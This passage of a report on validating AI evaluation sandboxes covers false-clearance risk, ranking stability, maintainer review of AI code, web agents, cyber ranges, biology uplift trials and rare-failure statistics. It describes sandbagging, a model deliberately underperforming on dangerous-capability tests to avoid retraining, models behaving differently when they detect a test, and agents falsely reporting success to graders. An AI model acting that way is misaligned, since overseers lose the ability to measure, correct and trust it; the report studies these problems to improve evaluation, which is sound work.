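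False clearance risk can also mislead. A sandbox that passed only ten very easy cases, all of which succeeded in reality, would have a false clearance risk of zero but would reject 905 good cases. Evaluators should therefore also report how many cases the sandbox passes and compare its false clearance risk with the overall failure rate. The two would be about equal if the verdicts were uninformative. Here, the failure rate is 8.5% overall and 5% among the cases the sandbox passes.

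Its 10% failure rate is also close to the real rate of 8.5%, but it identified fewer than half of the real failures. A company that compared only the rates would have overestimated its ability to tell good cases from bad ones.

False clearance risk is easier to measure than agreement because it requires real outcomes only for the cases that passed. To measure agreement, the company would also have to try the rejected cases in the real setting, which may be unsafe.

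### Smart-home passes on physical lights

Zhan and colleagues sent the same commands to a simulator called SimuHome and to real lights in a home. They fixed in advance how soon after each command to check the result, starting at 0.05 seconds. The home's own software might report the wrong state, so they used a camera to check the lights independently. Before each session, they tested whether the camera could clearly distinguish the light's on and off states. If it couldn't, or if a record was missing, they counted the result as an abstention instead of an agreement.

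The simulator passed all 240 trials. How many of those passes held up depended on the question:

| Question | Failures on the real lights |
|---|---|
| Was the change in place when the command returned as complete? | 240 of 240 |
| Did the software report the new state at the chosen moment? | 20 of 240 |
| Did the camera see the new state at the chosen moment? | 42 of 240 |
| Was the light in the right state once it had settled? | 0 of 240 |

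The false clearance risk for the same trials was therefore 100%, 8%, 17.5% or 0%. All 42 failures on camera occurred while a light was switching off, at checks made within a quarter of a second. These failures matter for an agent that checks the result immediately after acting, but not for a person who only wants the bedroom dark.

The results also depended on the devices. In another 200 trials, at an office and a second home, the researchers found no false clearances in the completed, reported or settled state. The devices there reported a change only after confirming it. But the cameras couldn't time changes of less than a second, so these trials couldn't answer the question on which the 42 failures had occurred.

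Matching cases is harder when an agent chooses its own actions. An agent that planned its steps in advance took the intended action in all 32 physical trials, and the camera recorded 12 failures. Another that decided one step at a time took the intended action in only 23 of 32. In the other nine, it did something else or nothing, so the researchers could not tell whether the simulator's pass would have held.

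### Predicting which passes will fail

The researchers also tested whether they could predict false clearances. They used earlier trials to calculate a failure rate for each combination of question, switching direction and device arrangement. Without changing these rates, they tested them on a door sensor that switches a lamp, an arrangement they had not yet measured physically. The passes in this test came from the home's real software connected to virtual devices, so the test did not measure the simulator's own passes.

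The physical evidence came from only 132 trials in eleven sessions, all in one home. The researchers used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where lower is better. If a method assigns a 20% risk of failure to a pass that then fails, that case scores 0.64.

| Basis of the prediction | First 3 sessions | Next 8 sessions |
|---|---|---|
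| The pass alone, with a fixed 1% risk | 0.191 | 0.317 |
| Average failure rates that ignore which question the check asks | 0.162 | 0.200 |
| A lookup of how long each device usually takes | 0.164 | 0.034 |
| The frozen risk profile | 0.111 | 0.088 |

The profile beat the average rates in all eleven sessions, but the simple lookup beat the profile in seven of the last eight. The researchers ran those eight sessions in one day and controlled the light with curtains. They suggest that a lookup does best in stable conditions and that the profile may hold up better in changing ones. This is still a hypothesis, because the profile's lead over the lookup in the first three sessions could be due to chance.

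Six of the last eight sessions also had identical results in all twelve trials. The eight sessions therefore provide much less evidence than eight independent ones would, and the reported p-value of 0.004 for the profile's eight wins over the average rates overstates the strength of the result.

Adding a second simulator, S5-HES, did not help. The researchers compared both simulators' verdicts with 160 stored physical results, and the two simulators gave the same verdict in every trial where both gave one. S5-HES advances in steps of a tenth of a second, so it gave no verdict on the 40 trials with the earliest check. Requiring a pass from both simulators reduced the camera-based false clearance risk from 18.75% to 17.5%, but only because it excluded those 40 trials. A company that adds a second sandbox should check whether it ever detects a real failure that the first one missed.

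### Measuring whether a ranking holds

Rank correlation measures how well a sandbox preserves the order of several agents. The usual version, Spearman's, compares each agent's rank in the sandbox with its rank in reality. If d is the difference between an agent's two ranks and n is the number of agents, then, when there are no ties:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1))

A ρ of 1 means the two rankings have the same order, 0 means they have no relationship, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Suppose five agents rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 in the sandbox and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 in reality. Four of them are one place off, so Σd² is 4 and ρ is 0.8.

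The robot-navigation study by Kadian and colleagues is an early example of this kind of check, although it used Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely the scores themselves follow a straight line. The study also counted how many pairs of programs changed order between the simulator and the real robot. On a score that rewards direct routes as well as success, 9 of the 36 pairs changed order, and 5 still did after the researchers tuned the simulator.

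In any sandbox, a test that nearly every agent passes cannot rank those agents, even if each pass is correct. Before tuning, all but one of the nine programs succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their success rates on the real robot varied widely.

Rank correlation doesn't account for the size of the performance gap between agents ranked in the wrong order. Suppose three agents complete 80%, 78% and 40% of real tasks. A sandbox that swaps the first two and one that swaps the last two both get ρ = 0.5, although the second error could lead a company to choose an agent that is 38 points worse. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure that accounts for these gaps, called mean maximum rank violation. For each agent, it takes the largest real performance gap among the pairs that the sandbox puts in the wrong order,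 then averages these gaps over all agents. In the example, the first swap scores 1.3 points and the second 25.3.

In SIMPLER, a set of simulated scenes for robot arms, the average violation on this measure was 5.6 points across six control programs and three kinds of task. The average Pearson correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.924. The six included one program at three stages of training, one of them at the very beginning. Such large differences in ability are easier to rank than the small ones between competing products.

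Later studies show that the result does not hold for every simulator or every measure. *AutoEval* (2025), which automated trials on real robots, found that its own system matched human-run trials more closely than SIMPLER did. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) found a correlation of −0.475 between real results and results on a general simulated benchmark, compared with 0.895 for simulations built to match the real setup.

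*MANIGUARD* (2026) compared three robot control programs in simulation and on a physical arm. The simulation ranked them in the same order as the physical trials in all four settings, but its rates of safety violations were almost unrelated to the real ones (correlation 0.09). One program opened a drawer only after knocking over an object, in both simulation and reality. The simulation could therefore reveal a kind of failure without predicting how often it would happen. With only 30 runs per program in each setting, some of the mismatch could be due to chance.

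### A competition with hidden tasks

Rankings of AI agents can change even between two sets of sandbox tasks. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to improve agents that help maintain industrial equipment, such as chillers. On the track where teams improved how an agent carried out a fixed plan, the rank correlation between scores on the public and hidden tasks was −0.13.

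That figure comes from only 13 teams, because most registered teams never produced a valid score. The public test had 11 scenarios, so each was worth about 9 points, and the 13 teams had only five different scores. The public leader fell from 72.73% to 45.45%, equivalent to a drop from 8 of 11 scenarios to 5. The hidden scenarios also involved unfamiliar kinds of equipment, so the change in rankings reflects harder generalization as well as chance.

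Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, call the result only suggestive, with a 95% interval from about −0.64 to +0.45. That interval is too wide to show whether the public ranking was useless or moderately informative. But all of it is well below 0.85, the level at which they would consider rankings stable enough that their concern would not apply.

On the planning track, the correlation between public and hidden scores across 20 teams was 0.69, but the average score fell from 54.0% on the public tasks to 42.7% on the hidden ones. Selection may explain part of that drop, because the organizers used each team's best public submission, and the best of several attempts is usually partly lucky.

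The hidden tasks ran in the same kind of contained setting as the public ones, so nobody knows how the agents would rank in a working plant. But a developer without deployment data can check whether a ranking holds when the tasks change. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* proposes three checks, from mild to severe: holding back a random sample of tasks, testing on a kind of equipment left out of the original ranking, and rewording requests or renaming the equipment in them. Passing the first check is only weak evidence for the ranking because the new tasks resemble the old ones, but failing it is strong evidence against the ranking.

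### Whether maintainers accept code that passes its tests

Software projects offer a more realistic comparison because the people who maintain them decide which changes to accept. METR asked four maintainers from three projects to review 296 AI-written fixes from SWE-bench Verified without telling them who had written each one. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted, and this time they accepted only 68% of them.

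METR scaled the acceptance rates so that 68% counted as 100%. For example, if maintainers accepted fixes for 34% of a model's tasks, METR reported 50%. After this adjustment, acceptance rates were still about 24 percentage points below test scores on average, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the average difference was 35 points, part of which reflects variation in the maintainers' own judgments.

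Reviewers rejected some fixes over style or project conventions, and others because they did not solve the problem or broke other code. The test was harsher than ordinary work because the models had one attempt and no chance to respond to comments. The adjusted gap ranged from 18 to 43 points across projects. METR had only one reviewer for the project with the largest gap, so that person's strictness may explain part of it.

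The order of the models changed too. METR estimated the length of task, in human working time, that each model would complete half the time. GPT-5 ranked second of five models when tests judged the work, at 39 minutes, but tied for last when maintainers did, at 2 minutes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first both times, though its estimate fell from 50 minutes to 8. These estimates are unstable because the benchmark covers a narrow range of task lengths. Still, a company choosing between the lower-ranked models might have chosen differently after asking maintainers.

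The newest model in that study dates from 2025. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a test, released by the coding company Cognition in June 2026, that tries to include maintainers' standards in the grading. Maintainers of 36 projects helped write its 150 tasks and specified which faults would block acceptance. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks.

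One task asked for a new function to print all warnings. Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but printed the rest directly. The output was correct, but if someone later changed where the function sends warnings, the remaining lines would still go to the old destination. This code would pass an ordinary test of its output, but it fails the maintainer's criteria.

FrontierCode is still a sandbox because programs and language models apply the maintainers' criteria. To validate it, researchers could give passing fixes to maintainers who didn't write the criteria and count how many they accept.

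Even accepted code may need repair later. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 accepted changes written by AI agents and found that the odds of a later fix were 1.62 times those for human-written changes in the same projects. If 10% of human changes needed a fix, about 15% of the agents' changes would. The changes that later needed fixing looked almost the same as the others when maintainers accepted them, so a stricter review might not have caught them. The company in the earlier examples would need to track its coding agent's accepted changes for some weeks before counting a sandbox pass as confirmed.

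### Whether web agents' scores hold on live sites

Web agents, which operate websites through a browser, are often cited as an example of high test scores that fall sharply in real use. Developers had reported success rates close to 90% for some recent agents on an older test, WebVoyager. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested six web agents on 300 tasks across 136 live websites. Human reviewers judged that OpenAI's Operator completed 61.3% of the tasks, Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 56.3%, and the other four completed about 30% each.

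WebVoyager also uses live websites, so the gap does not measure the difference between a sandbox and reality. The researchers attribute it to faults in WebVoyager, which covered only 15 websites and included many easy tasks. A simple program that searched Google and opened one result solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks, compared with 22% of a sample from the new test. WebVoyager's automatic grader also tended to mark tasks as solved when agents falsely reported success. A test on live websites can therefore still have unrepresentative tasks and incorrect grading.

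The older scores had also given a false impression of progress between agents. Of the five newer agents, only Operator and Claude Computer Use 3.7 did better than SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024.

Later in 2025, the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran the same 300-task benchmark with 12 language models and two agent scaffolds. The best combination, GPT-5 with SeeAct, scored 42.3%. This score is not directly comparable to Operator's 61.3%, because the scaffolds were different and live websites change between tests. Agents have improved considerably since 2025, so neither figure shows what they can do now.

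A live test can also make an agent look worse than it is. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) points out that a failure on a live site may be the agent's fault, or the site may have blocked the agent or left out information it needed. A company deciding whether to deploy an agent on those sites should count both kinds of failure, but one comparing two agents' abilities needs to separate them.

Adding faults to a controlled test avoids some of this confusion because the tasks stay the same. *WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) added common website problems, such as network errors and unexpected pop-ups, to three existing web benchmarks, and success rates fell significantly. How much these problems affect success rates in live use depends on how often they occur there, as with the altered tasks in AgentRobustBench.

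*WebForge* (2026) generates whole websites with pop-ups and delays included, but it cannot reproduce live prices, several people editing at once, or databases that keep their state between visits. As evidence that its results carry over, it reports that its leading models rank in broadly the same order on other web benchmarks, including one with the same top two. This is weak evidence because it covers only a few models, and the order of even three would match by chance one time in six. The comparison also doesn't include people's everyday use of web agents.

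None of these studies ran the same agents on the same tasks in a replica and on the live site with the same grader. Evaluators could do this to measure the effect of the live setting, alternating between the two versions so that both cover the same period. They could also have a person attempt each live task at about the same time as the agent. If both fail, the cause is more likely to be the site than the agent.

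## Judging dangerous capabilities and rare failures without deployment data

Evaluators can compare a web agent's results in a replica with its results on the live site because a failed booking does little harm. They can't do the same for the most serious risks. No developer can release a model to find out how many people will use it to build a biological weapon. Live tests of hacking agents can hurt outsiders, as UK AISI discovered when agents in its July exercise acted against real people. Deployment will eventually produce data on very rare failures, but the first recorded failure may be the one the evaluation was meant to prevent.

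### Extrapolating beyond the tested conditions

Engineers often need predictions for conditions in which a simulation hasn't been validated. They can support these predictions by testing parts of the system, using closer substitutes for the real system, and stating wider uncertainty.

NASA recommends validating a simulation piece by piece while engineers build and test the real system. Engineers learn more about a component by testing it before it interacts with many others, and once they trust their model of that component, they can leave it fixed as they move to larger assemblies. Evaluators can likewise test separately whether an agent finds weaknesses in software, exploits them, and moves from one machine to another, without letting it attack a company.

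Combining the results is harder. Suppose an operation has ten stages and the agent completes each one in 90% of separate tests. If the stages are independent, it will complete all ten in about 35% of attempts. The real figure could be higher, because an agent that gets stuck can try another route, or lower, because each separate test starts from a clean state, while in a full operation an early mistake may alert the defenders. Evaluators therefore need some end-to-end tests as well.

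Verification matters more when there is no deployment data. NASA warns that validating a simulation before verifying it gives no reliable basis for trusting it outside the scenarios used for validation. Two errors may cancel out in the tested conditions but not elsewhere.

Evaluators have to extrapolate less when the test environment is closer to the real system. UK AISI spent two weeks using AI models to look for security misconfigurations in a staging version (a test copy) of its own research platform, and fixed several real problems that the models found. In explaining a similar pilot, the UK government said that synthetic environments give only a limited understanding of real-world use.

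Sometimes part of a sandboxed test is real, such as the software being attacked. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model found and exploited previously unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software and mobile systems. Because people run the same software outside the sandbox, readers can conclude without extrapolating that the vulnerabilities exist there too. It is still uncertain whether an attacker could reach that software inside a defended network.

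Evaluators should state more uncertainty the further a prediction moves from the tested conditions, but no formula gives the amount. Suppose a sandbox's rates have stayed within a factor of two of real rates on ordinary tasks, and it now gives a rate of 0.1% for a kind of task that nobody has checked. A range of 0.05% to 0.2% would assume that the sandbox is just as accurate on the new task. If it was once wrong by a factor of ten when evaluators moved it to new tasks, 0.01% to 1% is easier to defend. If the highest acceptable rate is 0.5%, the real rate could then be above or below it, so the result can't settle the decision.

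### Why a success shows more than a failure

When an agent succeeds in a sound sandbox, evaluators know that it has the capability under those conditions. UK AISI made a careful claim of this kind after Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack, stating a minimum capability and the conditions. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* quotes its conclusion that the model was "at least" capable of attacking small, weakly defended networks to which it already had access.

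A failed test is evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability only if the model had good tools, enough attempts and no reason to underperform. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for drawing out a model's full ability, and poor elicitation can make a capable model look harmless.

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) shows how much an agent's tools matter. AI agents and ten professionals looked for vulnerabilities in a university's live network of about 8,000 machines, and the researchers scored the findings for technical difficulty and severity. They ran GPT-5 in several scaffolds, including ARTEMIS, which they had built for long security tasks. They also compared ARTEMIS with an older scaffold, CyAgent, on Cybench, a benchmark of self-contained security puzzles.

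| Scaffold running GPT-5 | Cybench puzzles solved | Score on the live network | Professionals outscored |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS | 48.6% | 53.2 | 5 of 10 |
| Codex | Not tested | 38.6 | 2 of 10 |
| CyAgent | 45.9% | 19.4 | 0 of 10 |

Lin and colleagues attribute the small difference on Cybench to chance. An evaluator choosing a scaffold from those scores would have had no reason to prefer ARTEMIS, and if they had used CyAgent, they would have concluded that GPT-5 was worse than every professional. Each agent was run only once on the live network, so the exact scores are uncertain.

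Three other scaffolds found nothing. One stalled early, and Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task. ARTEMIS used the same underlying models without any refusals, so the refusals were not evidence that the models lacked the ability. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of biology agents, leaves refused tasks out of its scores. That is better than counting them as failures, but if a model refuses the hardest tasks, its score on the rest may overstate its ability.

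The number of attempts matters because an attacker may need only one success. If an agent succeeds in 10% of attempts, ten attempts will all fail about 35% of the time. Ten failures in a row are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a success rate as high as 26%.

Evaluators can also give hints to find out why an agent failed. Lin and colleagues chose four vulnerabilities that professionals had found and ARTEMIS had missed, then asked ARTEMIS to look for each one with five levels of help. It found the target vulnerability in 8 of 20 attempts, and found each of the four at least once. They conclude that ARTEMIS mainly had trouble recognizing what to look for, and that it had the technical skill to do the rest. This matters if evaluators are worried about a skilled person working with the agent, because that person could supply the missing hint.

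A model might also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. A model that recognizes a test of dangerous capabilities may have a reason to fail it if a high score would lead the developer to restrict or retrain the model. Its low score would look the same as that of a model that lacks the capability.

Evaluators can look for sandbagging by pairing each dangerous task with a harmless one that needs the same skills. Suppose a model completes 80% of the harmless tasks and 20% of the dangerous ones. It may lack some specialized knowledge, be refusing without saying so, or be holding back, and its logs may help distinguish these. Evaluators can also train the model briefly on a few worked solutions. If its score then rises more than those examples could plausibly explain, it probably had the ability already. But *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al.,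 2025) notes that methods that search for a behavior, including this kind of training, can miss it, so a check that finds nothing makes sandbagging less likely but doesn't rule it out.

### Simulated, live and defended networks

A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practicing attacks and defense. UK AISI reported that in spring 2026 a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the institute's range "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10. The earlier version had completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and finished 22 of its 32 steps on average. Counting completed steps shows how close an agent comes to finishing a range that it rarely or never completes.

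UK AISI acknowledged that these ranges had no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alerts. An agent could therefore succeed with methods that a real security team would notice and stop.

The institute has since built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that both models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved it in 11 runs and that its twelfth stopped because of an unrelated infrastructure fault.

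Twelve successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%, and that estimate applies only to this network. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the differences the institute reported between the range and a real company. The range had automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI responded to alerts. One Windows security feature was off because it did not work well in the simulation. The network was small, with no real users, no cloud services and none of the old systems that accumulate in most organizations. A faulty router setting also let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

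That fault weakens any claim that the models can get through the outer layer, but they still had to defeat the hardened systems inside. Other limits make the result an underestimate. The institute notes that a better scaffold, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could improve performance. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost only $168, so an attacker could easily afford more attempts. However, the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, so the result does not show what the public could do with them.

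The ARTEMIS study used a real network but not a realistic defense, because the university's IT staff knew about the test and approved flagged actions they would normally have blocked. Under those conditions, the best version of ARTEMIS, which combined several AI models, outscored nine of the ten professionals. About 18% of its reported findings were invalid, while eight of the professionals reported no invalid findings. It also had trouble with graphical interfaces and missed a serious flaw that eight of the ten professionals found. But both versions of ARTEMIS exploited an outdated server that the professionals gave up on when their browsers would not load it. A replica with only one kind of system would have given the wrong impression of how agents compare with people.

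AI attackers succeed less often in tests with an active defender. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) reports that they succeeded 41% to 100% of the time, depending on the scenario, on ranges with no active defender. When an automated defender closed connections and changed rules during the attack, success fell to between 0% and 55%, according to Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense*. Alias Robotics is a security company that promotes automated defense, so it has an interest in that result. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* also points out that better AI models help both attackers and defenders, so a result against one defender may not hold against the next. Such a result also offers little reassurance to a company that has no such defender.

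Reports of real attacks can only partly substitute for a comparator. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen more AI-assisted attacks since September, none of which exploited new kinds of weakness. This neither confirms nor contradicts the Zero Energy result, because the attackers often used cheap open models, and criminals who can get in through familiar weaknesses have little reason to try anything harder. Such reports also omit undetected attacks.

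The NCSC nevertheless acted on the Zero Energy result. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), it advised organizations to reassess their resilience. A sandbox success is enough evidence for that advice, because if the range was too easy, organizations will have done some security work that was less urgent than it seemed. A developer would need much stronger evidence than a failure on the range to justify releasing a model without safeguards.

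### Biology questions and laboratory work

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, as METR (2026) recounts. Those questions, which experts wrote in technical language, test the model alone. The misuse concern is whether a model could let an untrained person do laboratory work that they could not otherwise do. Evaluators call that gain uplift, and because they cannot measure it on a real weapon, they use harmless tasks that need similar skills.

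*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) took a step toward answering that question by having novices answer biology questions and complete computer-based tasks with or without AI. Accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it, or about 3.4 times. The paper reports that AI made novices 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a correct answer.

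In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested novices in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the filters that block dangerous biology questions. Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the production of a virus not known to cause disease from its genetic sequence. Staff judged the results without knowing which group a sample came from, and the researchers had preregistered their main measure, completion of the three core tasks.

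| Measure | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average score on virology questions, computer-based study | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Average score on questions about human pathogens, computer-based study | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, laboratory trial | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Completed all three core tasks, laboratory trial | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The last row is 5 of 76 people against 4 of 77, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons why the gains on questions did not carry over. A novice may not notice a wrong answer or know what to ask next. The models often gave incorrect sequences and materials for one of the tasks. Some skills are easier to learn by watching, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

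AI may have made a difference that the trial failed to detect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but the tasks were much harder than expected. With so few completions, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion. The 95% interval for the ratio of the completion rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI raising completion from 6.6% to about 17%.

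Partial progress was more informative. The AI group had a higher completion rate than the comparison group on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In an analysis they chose after seeing the results, the researchers combined all the tasks and estimated that AI raises success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. The upper limit is useful for decisions, but it applies only to average novices, those models and single tasks.

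Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access never showed a model an image of their work. A determined person might use the models better, although participants who used them more did not do better at growing cells. Newer tools may also reduce the need for manual skill. *ABC-Bench* reports that one model wrote a procedure that assembled DNA when the model ran it on a laboratory robot. A trial in which people do everything by hand does not validate predictions about people who can use such robots.

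Few other trials have taken place in a laboratory, and Hong and colleagues describe the earlier ones as either short or pilots with at most ten participants. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* recruited employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never done such work, partly to teach researchers how to run these studies. Developers more often test planning. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a planning trial in which Claude Opus 4 improved people's results by a factor of 2.53 and Claude Sonnet 4 by a factor of 1.70. It also lists a laboratory trial with eight people that found no evidence of uplift. The difference could mean that good plans don't lead to good laboratory work, or only that eight people were too few to show an effect.

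*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a study of whether the developer Reflection's new model gave a novice more help with planning than an existing model, Kimi K3, did. This question is easier to answer than how dangerous the new model is, and it fits a decision that depends on how much risk one more release would add. But Reflection states that the study was too small for statistical significance, covered a single pathogen and included no laboratory work. A study that small can't show that the added risk is low, even if it finds no difference.

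Even after a perfect laboratory trial, researchers would have to use judgment to get from success at harmless tasks to the chance of a catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes one attempt, in which forecasters predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely. Nobody can check that estimate, but researchers could check the forecasters' predicted completion rates, 12% without AI and 27% with it, and these were too high. The forecasters' risk estimates moved closer together after they saw the trial's results and each other's forecasts, but this agreement is not evidence that the estimates are right.

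### What a test without failures can rule out

For rare failures, the evaluator's problem is the number of runs. Suppose the company with the coding agent looks for irreversible deletions and sees none in its 3,000 sandbox runs. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none in N runs is (1 − p)^N. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible, which is approximately:

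p ≈ 3 ÷ N

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 runs with no irreversible deletions, the rate could still be as high as 0.1%, or 0.12% using a slightly more cautious two-sided interval. The company expects 480,000 tasks in 12 weeks, so hundreds of irreversible deletions could occur even if the test had none.

| Runs without a failure | Highest plausible rate | Failures in 480,000 tasks at that rate |
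|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 4,800 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 480 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | About 5 |

A very large test can still miss a failure that will appear in deployment. If a model fails once in ten million uses, a test of a million samples has only about a 10% chance of containing a failure, but a billion requests in deployment would produce about 100 failures. The hundreds of thousands of conversations that OpenAI replayed for its forecasts would probably have missed a failure this rare.

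The rule assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use. If the 3,000 runs are 30 tasks repeated 100 times each, the company has learned a lot about those 30 tasks and much less about others. A type of request that always causes a deletion could make up nearly 10% of real work and still be missing from a random sample of 30 tasks. For rare failures, adding more varied tasks is therefore usually more useful than repeating the same ones.

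### Testing risky cases more often

Evaluators can get more from the same number of runs by testing risky cases more often than they occur, then weighting the results by how common each kind of case is in deployment:

overall rate = (share of risky cases × their failure rate) + (share of ordinary cases × their failure rate)

Suppose 1% of the coding agent's tasks in deployment involve files that exist in only one copy. A random set of 3,000 tasks would include about 30 of these risky tasks. The company instead runs 2,000 risky tasks and 1,000 ordinary ones. The agent makes an irreversible deletion in 20 of the risky tasks, or 1%, and in none of the ordinary ones. Since risky tasks are 1% of tasks in deployment, the weighted estimate of the failure rate is 1% × 1%, or 0.01%. Without the weights, the estimate would be 20 failures in 3,000 runs, or 0.67%, which is about 67 times too high.

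But the company can't yet say that the rate is close to 0.01%. By the rule of three, 1,000 ordinary runs without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.3%, and ordinary tasks are 99% of the work. The overall rate could therefore be about 0.3%, whereas 3,000 random runs without a failure would have limited it to about 0.1%. Concentrating on risky cases helps only if the company has a separate reason to believe that ordinary ones are safe. If backups make an irreversible loss impossible in ordinary tasks, the only uncertainty left is chance variation in the 2,000 risky runs, which puts the overall rate between about 0.006% and 0.015%.

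The weights also have to be right. If single-copy files appear in 3% of real tasks, the estimate triples. The risky tasks in the sandbox must resemble those in deployment too. Jones and colleagues note that an automatic search for prompts that cause a failure can find cases too rare to ever come up in use, and evaluators can't weight a case without knowing how common it is.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

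Jones and colleagues developed a way to forecast failures that a test never produced. It relies on the fact that a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. A prompt that gets a safe answer in the test may have a 1-in-10,000 chance of getting a harmful one, and this chance is informative even if the harmful answer never appears. The method has four steps:

1. For each test prompt, estimate the probability p that the model's answer shows the behavior.
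2. Convert each probability to a score, s = −log(−log p), which spreads out the small values.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log(1/n) = a·s + b, where 1/n is the share of prompts that score at least s.
4. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected in deployment, and convert the score back to a probability.

In the following invented example, evaluators have tested 1,000 prompts. The first two rows come from the test, and the rest continue the line.

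| Number of prompts | Typical chance that the riskiest one produces the behavior |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 |
| 1,000,000 | About 1 in 3 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts halves the number of zeros in the riskiest prompt's odds of producing the behavior, for example from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. A test that sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 prompts would almost certainly not show the behavior, but the riskiest of a million prompts would produce it about a third of the time.

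To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous substances, made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, and compared the forecasts with the larger sets. The forecast for the riskiest prompt was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to the scores of all the prompts. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some of the misses were very large. With errors that large, the forecasts are useful mainly for deciding which behaviors to investigate.

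The forecast depends on the line staying straight beyond the tested prompts. Statistical theory gives some reason to expect this, but the line is fitted to only ten points, so a different sample of prompts can change it a lot. Jones and colleagues tested the method on deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the evaluation. They expect it to extend to billions of prompts, but that is hard to check.

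The test prompts must also come from the same mix as deployment prompts. This assumption fails when attackers change their prompts after seeing the model's answers, or when users find new uses for the model. The method also cannot reveal a behavior that depends on a cue missing from every test prompt. If a model misbehaves only when it is convinced that nobody is testing it, and it recognizes every test prompt as a test, even the highest measured probabilities will be close to zero and the line will predict a safe deployment.

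Testing agents for rare failures also takes many more runs. In most of the experiments, the researchers calculated the probability of one specific harmful answer directly from the model, which takes a single step. An agent can reach a destructive action through many different sequences of steps, so evaluators would have to run each task many times. Repeating 1,000 coding tasks 100 times each takes 100,000 runs, and would probably still show no failures on a task that the agent fails once in 10,000 attempts. The company could instead extrapolate from a more common warning sign, such as an attempted deletion that a safeguard blocked, if it has evidence that the rates of the warning sign and the destructive action rise and fall together.

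## Reaching, recording and renewing the verdict

A developer deciding on a release may know that its grader is accurate, that its simulated users are too patient, and that the agent recognized some of the tests. The developer then has to combine these findings into one judgment about whether the sandbox is credible enough for the decision, record how it reached that judgment, and notice when the judgment no longer applies.

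### The minimum rule

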